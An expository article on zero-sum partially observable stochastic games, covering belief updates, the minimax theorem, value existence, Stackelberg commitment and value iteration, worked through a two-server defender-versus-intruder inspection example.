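# Zero-sum dynamic games with partial observation and the security of autonomous agents

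## What is a zero-sum dynamic game with partial observation?

A zero-sum dynamic game with partial observation is a mathematical model of two opponents who act repeatedly in a changing situation that at least one of them cannot fully see. "Zero-sum" means that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Researchers usually write such games as *partially observable stochastic games*, or POSGs, where "stochastic" means that chance affects how the situation changes. Examples include poker, pursuit and evasion, patrolling, and the defence of computer networks.

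*Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, by Hammar and Alpcan, describes a small game between a network operator and an attacker. The network has N components, and the attacker may have compromised any number of them, from none to all. At each step, the operator either waits or restores every component, which brings the number compromised back to zero. The attacker either waits or tries to compromise one more component, which succeeds with probability 0.2. Only the attacker knows how many components are compromised, so the operator has to use indirect signs to decide when to restore them.

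The operator faces an opponent, a situation that carries over from one step to the next, and a hidden count. Older models each handle some of these difficulties but not all of them, and the partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is easiest to understand by starting with those models.

### From one move to many

The matrix game is the basic model of simultaneous choice, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also starts from it. Suppose an intruder hides on one of two servers, L or R, and the defender may inspect one of them once. Neither sees the other's choice. The defender's choice is a row of the matrix, the intruder's choice is a column, and the entry where they meet is what the defender wins.

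| | Intruder on L | Intruder on R |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect L** | 1 | 0 |
| **Inspect R** | 0 | 1 |

A defender who always inspects L never wins against an intruder who expects this. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin to choose where to inspect, it wins half the time wherever the intruder hides. The intruder can also choose a hiding place by coin toss, and then the defender cannot win more than half the time, however it inspects. The *value* of the game is the number that the defender can guarantee and the intruder can stop the defender from exceeding, which here is 1/2. From here on, the defender always maximises and the attacker minimises.

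Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended such a game over many steps. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), a retrospective on that paper, calls the result the first general dynamic model of a game. Play moves among a finite set of states. At each step both players see the current state, choose actions simultaneously, and then learn what the other did. The state and the two actions determine the defender's reward and the probabilities of the next state, so each player has to weigh an action's immediate reward against the state it may lead to. Later rewards count for less. The reward at step t, counting from 0, has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

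Since both players see everything except each other's current choice, a stochastic game comes apart into one matrix game per state. Write v(s) for the value of the game that starts in state s. Up to a change of scale, Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives this equation for it:

v(s) = Val [ r(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) v(s′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and Val is the value of the matrix game whose rows are the defender's actions a₁ and whose columns are the attacker's actions a₂. Together, the equations for all the states have exactly one solution, and each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state.

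One of Renault's examples is small enough to solve by hand. At each step, the defender chooses top or bottom and the attacker chooses left or right. If they choose top and left, the defender's payoff is 0 and both choose again. Top and right, or bottom and left, give the defender 1 at that step and every later one. Bottom and right give 0 at that step and every later one. Renault multiplies the total by 1 − γ, so that a payoff of 1 at every step has a total value of 1. If v is the value of the game and γ = 0.9, the players face a matrix with 0.9v in the top left corner, 0 in the bottom right corner and 1 in the other two. The value of that matrix is 1/(2 − 0.9v), and setting this equal to v gives v ≈ 0.76. The defender's optimal probability of playing top is also about 0.76, because bottom gives a higher payoff than top against left but 0 against right.

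### One agent who cannot see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a hidden state but no opponent. Suppose a faulty program, rather than an intruder, is running on server L or R, and at each step it moves to the other server with probability 0.3. If the operator inspects L and finds nothing, the program must be on R, so the operator gives it a 30 per cent chance of being on L after the next step.

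The 30 per cent is part of a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write the general rule for updating it after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) p(s′, o | s, a)

The agent takes each old state s with its weight in the old belief, follows every transition out of it, keeps only those that agree with the observation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions, so an agent in a POMDP can keep the belief and discard the record. The calculation uses only the old belief and the probabilities p, which are given in the problem.

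### The POSG

A POSG puts Shapley's second player back and leaves the state hidden. In the form that Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use, with the letters slightly changed, it consists of:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to the defender and to the attacker;
- O₁ and O₂, the observations that each of them may receive;
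- p(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the next state is s′ and the players observe o₁ and o₂, when they choose a₁ and a₂ in state s;
- r(s, a₁, a₂), the defender's reward, which is also the attacker's loss;
- γ, the discount factor;
- b₀, the initial belief, from which chance draws the first state.

Delage and colleagues also fix a last step, the *horizon*. Horák and colleagues let play continue forever and require γ below 1, which keeps the total discounted reward finite. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10. Discounting can also represent the chance that play stops, as Horák and colleagues mention for POMDPs. A factor of 0.9 per step has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

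A player sees the other player's action or the reward only if the observation includes it. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an unobserved reward in which a thief takes a wallet without looking inside. This matters in modelling because a defender who sees the reward at each step might infer the hidden state from it.

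A game in which players choose simultaneously is a special case. Delage and colleagues write Matching Pennies as a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) with two steps. One player chooses heads or tails at the first step, and the state records the choice. The other player chooses at the second step without knowing the first choice, because the only observation either player receives is blank.

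### The two-server game

The inspection problem from the matrix game becomes a POSG once the intruder can survive and move. The intruder starts on server L or server R with probabilities b₀(L) and b₀(R), which both players know. At each step, the defender inspects one server while the intruder simultaneously chooses which server to occupy next, possibly the same one. If the defender inspects the intruder's current server, the defender receives 1 and the game ends. Otherwise, the defender receives 0, the intruder occupies the server it chose, and the next step begins. The discount factor is 0.9.

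A capture is thus worth 1 at the first inspection, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third, and the defender gets 0 if the intruder is never caught. The game has three states: intruder on L, intruder on R, and game over. The defender observes only "hit" or "miss". The intruder sees its own location and every past inspection, but not the current one.

The intruder wants to delay its capture for as long as possible, while the defender wants to capture it as soon as possible. Each does badly if the other can predict its next choice.

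### Histories, strategies and solutions

A player's *history* is everything the player has done and observed so far. In the two-server game, the defender's history is a list of inspected servers, each followed by a miss. After ten misses, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. The intruder's history contains the whole course of play. *Perfect recall* means that no player forgets any part of their history. Kovařík and colleagues remark that a game played against real people cannot force a player to forget, though they accept that a particular agent may have limited memory.

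A *strategy* gives, for each history, the probability of each action. A player could also randomise by drawing one complete deterministic plan before play starts and following it. Kuhn's theorem shows that, under perfect recall, each method can achieve whatever the other can against any opponent, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (2020) relies on the theorem for this class of games.

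For a fixed initial belief b₀, let V(π₁, π₂) be the defender's expected total reward when the defender follows strategy π₁ and the attacker follows π₂. An attacker's *best response* to π₁ is a strategy that minimizes this reward, and a defender's best response to π₂ is one that maximizes it. Finding a best response is a single-agent problem, because an opponent with a fixed strategy can be treated as part of the environment. The other player then faces a POMDP or an easier problem.

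If the defender always inspects L, the intruder's best response is to go to R and stay there. The defender then catches the intruder only if chance initially placed it on L, so the expected payoff is b₀(L). Alternating between the servers works no better, because an intruder who knows the schedule can always move to the server that won't be inspected next, and only the first inspection can catch it. The same holds for every deterministic plan. If the intruder is equally likely to start on either server, no such plan guarantees more than 1/2, and the defender has to randomise to do better.

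The payoff of π₁ against a best response is what π₁ guarantees. The *value* of the game, V*(b₀), is the largest guarantee that any defender strategy offers, provided that the attacker can also hold the defender to that number, as is the case in finite games with discounting. As b₀ varies, V* becomes a function of the initial belief, the *value function*. Three further terms build on it:

- A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.
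- An *ε-equilibrium* is a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Algorithms usually aim for this.
- The *exploitability* of a defender strategy is the value minus what the strategy guarantees. For "always inspect L" it is V*(b₀) − b₀(L).

The defender's strategy in an ε-equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2ε. The defender's expected payoff in the equilibrium is at least the value of the game minus ε, because otherwise the defender could gain more than ε by switching to an optimal strategy. The attacker can lower that payoff by at most another ε by switching to a best response.

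A POSG with a fixed horizon can also be drawn as a game tree. Each node is one complete sequence of states and actions, and simultaneous moves appear one after the other. All the nodes at which a player has the same history form an *information set*, and the player cannot tell them apart. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, use this translation to apply the classical theorems about finite trees to POSGs. Kovařík and colleagues proved the converse, that every game tree with perfect recall, and in which players can keep track of time, comes from some POSG.

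### Why the defender's belief depends on the attacker's strategy

In a POMDP the agent computes its belief from the record and the known probabilities. A defender in a POSG who tries the same thing gets stuck, because the next state depends on an action that the defender did not see. Horák and colleagues fill the gap with the attacker's strategy. Let π₂(a₂ | s) be the probability that the attacker chooses a₂ at the current step in state s. If the defender holds belief b, takes action a₁ and observes o, the new belief is

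b′(s′) = (1/N) Σ b(s) π₂(a₂ | s) p(s′, o | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over all old states s and all attacker actions a₂, and N is the total probability of observing o after a₁. Dividing by N makes the new belief add up to 1. The probability with which the defender chose a₁ does not appear, since it cancels. Compared with the POMDP rule there is one new factor, π₂(a₂ | s). (If the attacker's choice depended on more of the past than the current state, the defender would have to keep probabilities for whole courses of play.)

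Here is one update in the two-server game. The defender believes the intruder is on L with probability 0.6 and on R with probability 0.4, inspects L, and misses. We assume that an intruder on R moves to L with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.7.

- An intruder on L would have been caught, so the old state L contributes nothing.
- The old state R contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the new location L.
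- It contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the new location R.

N is 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40, and the new belief is 0.3 for L and 0.7 for R. Under this belief, the intruder is more likely to be found at R at the next step.

Now assume instead that an intruder on R goes to L with probability 0.9. The contributions become 0.36 and 0.04, so the new belief is 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R, although the defender has done and seen the same things in both cases. The initial 0.6 does not affect this result, because a miss on L shows that the intruder was on R, and where it went next was entirely its own choice. If the inspection were less reliable, the result would still depend partly on the old belief.

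The first of these calculations gives the same 0.3 as the faulty program did, by the same arithmetic. But the intruder's 0.3 is an assumption about an opponent who would have every reason to change it on learning that the defender relied on it, whereas the program's hopping rate was a fact about the program. The problem is therefore circular. Where to inspect depends on the defender's belief, which depends on how the intruder moves, and a sensible intruder moves according to where it expects inspections. An equilibrium determines both strategies together. Once the defender has an equilibrium strategy, it needs only the history to play it, not a belief, because a strategy assigns probabilities to actions after each history.

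### Who sees what

How hard all this becomes depends on how the game distributes information.

In the easiest case, every action and every observation is public. Both players have the same history and the same belief, and the defender can use the observed a₂ in the update without any assumption about π₂. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, note that with public observations the players can be treated as playing on the shared belief. This is in effect Shapley's game with the belief in place of the visible state. The actions must be public too, because if both sides read the same alerts but the attacker's moves are hidden, the defender's update again requires an assumption about π₂.

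*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines information as public if all players can see it and all of them know this. Kovařík and colleagues show why the second condition matters with the example of a friend who would gladly fetch you from the airport. You know this, and the friend knows that you would like the lift, but if the two of you have never talked about it, a taxi is the safer choice. Many real games have both public and private information, such as the open bets and private cards in poker, so Kovařík and colleagues split each observation into a public and a private part. The split does not change what players can do in the game, but it lets an algorithm break the game into smaller pieces.

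In a *one-sided* game, the attacker sees everything that has happened: the state, both players' past actions and the defender's observations. The attacker does not know what the defender is choosing at that moment. The defender sees only its own actions and observations. Hammar and Alpcan give the example of a radar station that detects an aircraft only now and then, while the pilot always knows where the aircraft is. For network security, Horák and colleagues justify the assumption as a worst case. A defender can hardly find out how much an intruder has learned, perhaps with an insider's help, so it assumes the intruder has learned everything. This is probably too pessimistic about most intruders, who cannot read the defender's alerts. But it greatly simplifies the mathematics, because an attacker who sees the defender's whole history can work out the defender's belief.

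The two-server game is one-sided by its rules, and it would stay one-sided even if the intruder were not told about past inspections, because an intruder who was on R and is still free can infer that the defender inspected L. With a third server, an intruder who is not told can no longer infer which server was inspected. An intruder on the third server who survives a step knows only that the defender inspected one of the other two, and the defender, after a miss, knows only that the intruder was on one of the two uninspected servers. Both players now have private information. The defender's best choice depends on where the intruder is likely to be, which depends on what the intruder thinks the defender has already checked, and so on through beliefs about beliefs.

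## When does such a game have a value, and what does equilibrium play guarantee a defender?

A game has a value only if two calculations give the same number:

lower value = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂)

upper value = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V(π₁, π₂)

The lower value is the defender's payoff under best play when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. The upper value is the defender's payoff when the attacker commits first. Responding is never worse than going first, so the lower value cannot exceed the upper one, but the two can differ. In the one-off inspection of two servers, the defender gets 0 if it must name a server before the intruder hides, and 1 if it can respond to the intruder's choice. If both sides can randomize with private coin tosses, both values are 1/2.

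### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, showing that the lower and upper values are equal if each player has finitely many deterministic plans and may randomise among them. He later wrote that he could see no theory of games without it (recounted in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). The theorem makes no assumption about what the players can see, so it also covers games with hidden information.

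A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) with a fixed last step and finite sets of states, actions and observations meets the condition. Each player has finitely many histories and finitely many actions at each, so it has finitely many plans. We can therefore write the game as a matrix with a row for each defender plan, a column for each attacker plan, and the expected total reward in each entry. Suppose the two-server game stops after ten steps. A defender plan is a list of ten servers to inspect, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. The intruder's own route already reveals every past inspection, so its plan is a list of moves for each of the two starting servers. Only the first nine moves matter, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 columns. By Kuhn's theorem, the result also holds for strategies that randomise step by step. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) uses this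 argument to conclude that games with perfect recall have an equilibrium and a value.

If play never ends, the matrix is infinite and von Neumann's original theorem no longer applies. Horák and colleagues cite a generalisation for discounted games, but a direct argument also shows that these games have a value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ to the total, which is less than 0.0003. The game cut off after 100 steps has a value, and the lower and upper values of the endless game both lie between that value and 0.0003 above it. Moving the cut-off later shrinks this gap towards zero, so the lower and upper values must be equal.

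For the endless two-server game, one can find the value without any matrix if the intruder is equally likely to start on either server. Let the defender toss a fair coin before every inspection. Each inspection then catches the intruder with probability 1/2, wherever it has gone, and the expected payoff is

1/2 + (0.9 × 1/4) + (0.81 × 1/8) + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

If the intruder chooses every move by coin toss, each inspection again succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the defender does, so the payoff is still 10/11. One player can guarantee a payoff of at least 10/11 and the other can keep it from going higher, so the value of the game is 10/11.

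### A game without a value

Finiteness matters. Sion and Wolfe published a simple counterexample in 1957, which Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, examine again. The maximiser chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the minimiser simultaneously chooses a number y in the same range. The maximiser receives

- 1 if y is below x or above x + 1/2;
- −1 if y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2;
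- 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2.

The maximiser can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. No strategy guarantees more. The minimiser can hold the maximiser to 3/7, but no lower, by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The gap between 1/3 and 3/7 comes from the jumps in the payoff. Each player may want to choose a number just below 1/2, but no number below 1/2 is closest to it.

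Allowing only numbers on a fine grid makes the game finite and gives it a value, but Aspect and Ewerhart found that this value can depend on how the grid is set up. With an even number of intervals, it is 2/5 however fine the grid. With an odd number, it is 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how the modeller treats the points where the payoff jumps, and 1/2 lies outside the original gap. The definition of a POSG excludes continuous choices by requiring finite sets. But if a modeller has rounded a continuous choice, such as the exact moment of an attack, to fit that definition, the rounding may have determined the value.

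### Very long games

A discount factor γ sets how far ahead the players look. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If discounting is read as a probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step, the effective horizon is also the average length of play. Steps beyond it still count, and with γ = 0.9 those after the tenth carry about 35 per cent of the total weight.

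The exact horizon can affect a game's value even when the horizon is long. To compare horizons, we follow Renault and multiply the total reward by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average reward per step. Mertens conjectured in the 1980s that the value of this average always converges as γ approaches 1, and that the value of the average over n equally weighted steps converges to the same limit as n grows. A second conjecture was that a maximiser who knows everything the minimiser knows can guarantee this limit in long games. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved both with a game of seven states and two actions per player.

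Play in Ziliotto's game alternates between two phases. The defender receives 1 per step in the first, where only the attacker's actions matter, and 0 per step in the second, where only the defender's actions matter. The player in control therefore wants to end the phase, and can either wait or quit. Each step of waiting produces a public signal, good or bad with equal probability. A run of good signals makes quitting safer, but a bad signal cancels the run. If quitting fails, the current payoff continues forever.

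After n good signals in a row, the defender's risk of failure is 2⁻ⁿ, but a run of that length takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to arrive. The attacker faces the same trade-off, except that only every second good signal reduces its risk. The attacker can choose a risk of 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64, while the defender can also choose 1/8 or 1/32.

For γ close to 1, the ideal risk for both players is about √(2(1 − γ)). At an effective horizon of 512 steps this is 1/16, which both can choose. At 2,048 steps it is 1/32, which only the defender can choose, and at 8,192 steps it is 1/64, which both can choose again. As the horizon keeps quadrupling, the value alternates between getting close to 1/2 and getting close to 5/9, so it does not converge.

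This is an ordinary game in which both players see all the actions and signals and share the same belief about the state. Ziliotto also built a version in which the minimiser sees the state and the maximiser gets no signal about it, so assuming an all-seeing attacker does not remove the problem. Many narrower classes of games do behave as Mertens expected, and Saha (2014), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff*, obtained a value and optimal strategies for partially observed games without discounting. The practical consequence for a discounted model is limited because the value exists for every γ below 1. However, a defender who raises γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 cannot assume that the average payoff will stay about the same.

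### What equilibrium play secures

Let π₁* and π₂* be an equilibrium. Since π₂* is a best response to π₁*, no attacker strategy π₂ gives the defender less:

V(π₁*, π₂) ≥ V(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂.

The defender can therefore guarantee V(π₁*, π₂*) by playing π₁*. Since π₁* is a best response to π₂*, the attacker can play π₂* to keep the defender from getting more than this, so V(π₁*, π₂*) is the value of the game.

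The inequality holds for every attacker strategy in the model, whatever the reason for choosing it. The attacker may be incompetent, may want something other than the defender's loss, or may not know that it is playing a game. The defender also does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because in a zero-sum game any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. However, the defender does need a correct model, with rewards that measure its own losses, and an exact equilibrium.

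The same inequality implies that the guarantee still holds if the real attacker is weaker than the modelled one. Taking away an action removes every strategy that uses it. Taking away information also removes strategies, because an attacker who cannot tell two histories apart has to act with the same probabilities after both. In either case the attacker chooses from a subset of the original strategies, so the minimum cannot be lower. If π₁* guarantees 10/11 against an intruder who sees everything, it guarantees at least 10/11 against one who sees less. Horák and colleagues rely on this when they recommend the all-seeing attacker as a worst case.

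Pęski worked out, for finite games, exactly when one distribution of information is better for the maximiser than another in every zero-sum game. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends his result to a broad class of infinite spaces. It follows that extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it.

In a zero-sum game, extra information cannot lower the payoff a player can guarantee, because the player can ignore it and the guarantee does not depend on the other player's cooperation. When payoffs are not zero-sum, extra information can hurt, as in an example from Bassan and colleagues, retold by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel. Two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first. If the guesses agree, each gets $2, and if they differ, the one who is right gets $6. When neither has seen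 the card, the second player contradicts the first and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. The first player would like to ignore the card and guess at random, but the second would then have no reason to do the same.

### The price of assuming the worst

Safety against a stronger attacker can still require the defender to accept a large loss. Suppose a secret file is equally likely to be on either of two servers, and the defender does not know which. The attacker can raid one server. The defender can guard one server, or take both offline for a loss of 0.4. If the attacker gets the file, the defender loses 1.

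An attacker who knows where the file is raids that server, and the defender guards the wrong one half the time. The expected loss from guarding is therefore 0.5, so the defender should go offline and accept a loss of 0.4. An attacker who does not know where the file is has to guess. If the defender chooses which server to guard by coin toss, this attacker raids the right server and finds it unguarded only a quarter of the time. Going offline still limits the loss to 0.4, as guaranteed, but the expected loss from guarding would have been only 0.25. Whether the defender should assume that the attacker knows the location depends on how likely that is, and the zero-sum model contains no probability for it.

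An attacker may also know too little about the defender's strategy. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies a player who commits to a random mix of actions that the opponent can observe only imperfectly. In one of its zero-sum examples, the player does better than if the opponent knew the mix exactly. The game's value is the payoff against an opponent who makes no mistakes about the mix.

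### Publishing the strategy but not the coin tosses

In the lower value, the attacker responds to π₁ after learning it. A defender who plays an equilibrium strategy can therefore publish it without losing anything. In the two-server game, for example, the defender can announce that it tosses a fair coin before every inspection, and the intruder gains nothing from knowing this.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a random mix of actions is not the same as choosing at random which action to commit to. In the second case, the opponent sees the chosen action before responding, so the randomness achieves nothing. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) gives the payoffs for Matching Pennies, where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Mixing heads and tails equally yields 0 on average, while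 a player who has to commit to a visible choice of heads or tails gets −1.

If the intruder learns all the coin tosses in advance, the defender does no better than with a fixed schedule, and its guarantee drops from 10/11 to 1/2. A program that schedules inspections using a random number generator with a guessable seed has this weakness, however well its probabilities are chosen. Revealing past tosses does no harm here, because the model already lets the intruder see past inspections.

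### Committing first when payoffs are not zero-sum

A *Stackelberg leader* is a player who commits first. By the minimax theorem, leading does not change a player's payoff in a zero-sum game, because the lower value, which the leader gets, equals the value of simultaneous play.

Once the players' interests are not exactly opposed, commitment can pay. Conitzer uses this game, in which the first number in each entry is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

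| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up is better for the first player whatever the second does. The second player knows this and chooses Left, so each gets 1. A leader who can commit to Down makes Right the better reply and gets 2. Committing to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49 still makes Right the better reply and raises the leader's payoff to 2.49. This payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability of Down falls toward 0.5. Commitment helps here because it moves the follower to a reply that suits both players better, and a zero-sum game has no such reply. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* shows that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are, in general, at least as high as those from simultaneous play.

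A defender who does not know whether the attacker has watched its routine may not know whether to use its best commitment or an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in games where a defender spreads limited guards over several targets, an attacker picks one, and the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. They proved that the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The defender can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The condition holds for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, where each guard covers one target, but not for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours.

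Where the condition fails, the difference can be large. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with a single guard who covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the defender commits to covering each pair half the time, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and a slight adjustment makes target 1 the better choice, giving the defender about 9.5. In simultaneous play, the attacker never attacks targets 3 and 4, so the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender uses the half-and-half strategy but the attacker has not seen it and attacks target 2, the defender gets −2.5. In random tests, they found that such conflicts between commitment and simultaneous-play strategies were very rare when the attacker could hit only one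 target, but fairly common when it could hit several.

Equilibrium play also loses its guarantee. In another of their examples, the defender covers one of three targets, and catching the attacker at the first, second or third is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender. The attacker cares only about not being caught, so in equilibrium the defender covers each target a third of the time. Its expected payoff is 6/11 if the attacker picks targets with the equilibrium probabilities, but only 1/3 if the attacker always picks the first target. To guarantee an expected payoff of 6/11, the defender has to cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, as it would in the zero-sum game built from its own payoffs.

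### Averages and weak opponents

The guarantee applies to the defender's average result. In the one-off inspection, the value is 1/2, though no single inspection has that result. In the endless two-server game, the coin-tossing defender expects 0.91, but one intruder in eight survives the first three inspections, and about one in a thousand survives ten. A defender who faces many similar intruders will probably end up near the average, but one who faces a single serious attack may not. The value also does not distinguish a certain loss of 1 from a one per cent chance of losing 100. If the second is worse for the defender, the rewards have to reflect that before anyone solves the game.

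Equilibrium play may also gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose the intruder in the one-off inspection always hides on L. The coin-tossing defender still catches it only half the time, although always inspecting L would catch it every time. Inspecting L with probability 0.6 raises the payoff against this intruder to 0.6, but it lowers the guarantee to 0.4, because an intruder who notices will hide on R. In this game, the possible gain from exploiting a predictable intruder always equals the possible loss if the prediction is wrong.

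## How is the game solved when only the defender is uncertain of the state?

In a one-sided game, the defender needs a belief about the state but not about the attacker's beliefs, because the attacker knows the state. In equilibrium, both players know the defender's history and the attacker's strategy, so both can compute the defender's updated belief b. The three-server game becomes one-sided if the intruder learns, after each step, which server the defender inspected.

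Horák and colleagues describe this in terms of subgames. Once the defender has taken an action a₁ and received an observation o, both players know which subgame they are in and can work out its value without considering the others. Each subgame is itself a one-sided game with a new starting belief, so a function that gives the value for every starting belief also gives the value of every subgame.

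Assuming that only the defender is uncertain of the state rules out some ways of winning. Horák points out in *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* that in some games a player can win only by reasoning about the adversary's uncertainty.

### Alpha-vectors

Take any defender strategy and let the attacker respond as well as it can. The attacker sees the initial state before it acts, so it can pick a separate best response for each state. Let α(s) be the payoff that the defender's strategy guarantees when play starts in state s. At belief b, the strategy then guarantees

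α(b) = Σ b(s) α(s)

where the sum runs over all states. The list of numbers α(s) is the strategy's *alpha-vector*. The guarantee is linear in the belief, so one number per state describes it completely. If the attacker could not see the initial state, it would need a single response for all states, and the strategy might guarantee more than this weighted average.

Here are four defender strategies for the two-server game, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first two numbers in each row are the alpha-vector.

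| Strategy | Intruder starts on L | Intruder starts on R | Guarantee at belief 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin every time | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Inspect L, then toss coins | 1 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Inspect R, then toss coins | 0.818 | 1 | 0.909 |

The 0.818 is 0.9 × 10/11. If the first inspection misses, the defender still has the coin-tossing guarantee of 10/11, but one step later.

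For each belief, the value function V* gives the best guarantee that any strategy offers. Plotted against the belief, each strategy's guarantee is a straight line, and V* is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex. In the two-server game, its graph is a shallow V with its lowest point at belief 1/2. Convexity also fits the general rule that extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it.

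### The stage game

To compute V*, one can start with a guess V and improve it. Suppose the players will receive V(b′) for the rest of the game if the defender's next belief is b′. They then have only one step left to play, and Horák and colleagues call this the *stage game*. The defender chooses probabilities π₁ for its actions, and the attacker chooses probabilities π₂(a₂ | s) for each state s. The payoff is

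u(π₁, π₂) = E[ r(s, a₁, a₂) ] + γ Σ P(a₁, o) V(b′)

where E is the expected value, the sum runs over the defender's actions and observations, P(a₁, o) is the probability that a particular pair occurs, and b′ is the belief that follows from it under π₂. The attacker's choice of π₂ therefore matters in two ways. It affects the reward and the next state, and it also affects what the defender can infer.

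The *Bellman operator* H takes the guess V and returns a new function, HV, whose value at b is the value of the stage game at b:

(HV)(b) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂)

The order of max and min does not matter here, because the payoff is linear in π₁ and convex in π₂, and a version of the minimax theorem covers that case. The equation V* = HV* plays the same role as Shapley's equation for visible states, except that there is an equation for each of infinitely many beliefs.

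Applying H repeatedly converges to V* because H is a *contraction*. If two guesses V and W differ by at most C at every belief, then HV and HW differ by at most γC, because the two stage games have the same immediate rewards and differ only in their continuation values, which are multiplied by γ. V* is therefore the only function that H leaves unchanged. Starting from any convex guess, n applications of H reduce the largest error to at most γⁿ times its initial value.

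### Solving the two-server game

Let b be the defender's probability that the intruder is on L, and let p be the probability that the defender inspects L. An intruder now on L goes to L next with probability q_L, and one now on R goes to L next with probability q_R. The new belief is therefore q_R after a miss on L and q_L after a miss on R. The payoff of the stage game is

p [ b + γ(1 − b) V(q_R) ] + (1 − p) [ (1 − b) + γ b V(q_L) ]

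The intruder wants V(q_R) and V(q_L) to be as small as possible. V is convex and treats the two servers alike, so it is smallest at 1/2, and the intruder chooses its next server by coin toss whatever the defender does. Write v for V(1/2). The defender now compares the two brackets. Catching the intruder at once is worth 1, and missing it is worth only γv, so the defender inspects the likelier server:

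V(b) = max(b, 1 − b) + γv min(b, 1 − b)

At b = 1/2 this becomes v = 1/2 + γv/2, so v = 1/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9 that is 10/11, or about 0.909, which matches the result of the coin-toss argument.

The formula also covers uneven starting probabilities. If the intruder starts on L with probability 0.6, the value is 0.6 + 0.818 × 0.4 ≈ 0.927. With probability 0.9, it is about 0.982. In both cases the defender should inspect L first. If the defender misses, the intruder's coin toss returns the defender's belief to 1/2, so the starting probabilities no longer help.

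*Value iteration* reaches the same answer without any algebra. It starts from V = 0 and applies H repeatedly. After n applications, the result is the value of a game that stops after n inspections.

| Rounds | Alpha-vector for inspecting L first | Value at belief 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.45) | 0.725 |
| 3 | (1, 0.653) | 0.826 |
| 4 | (1, 0.744) | 0.872 |
| Limit | (1, 0.818) | 0.909 |

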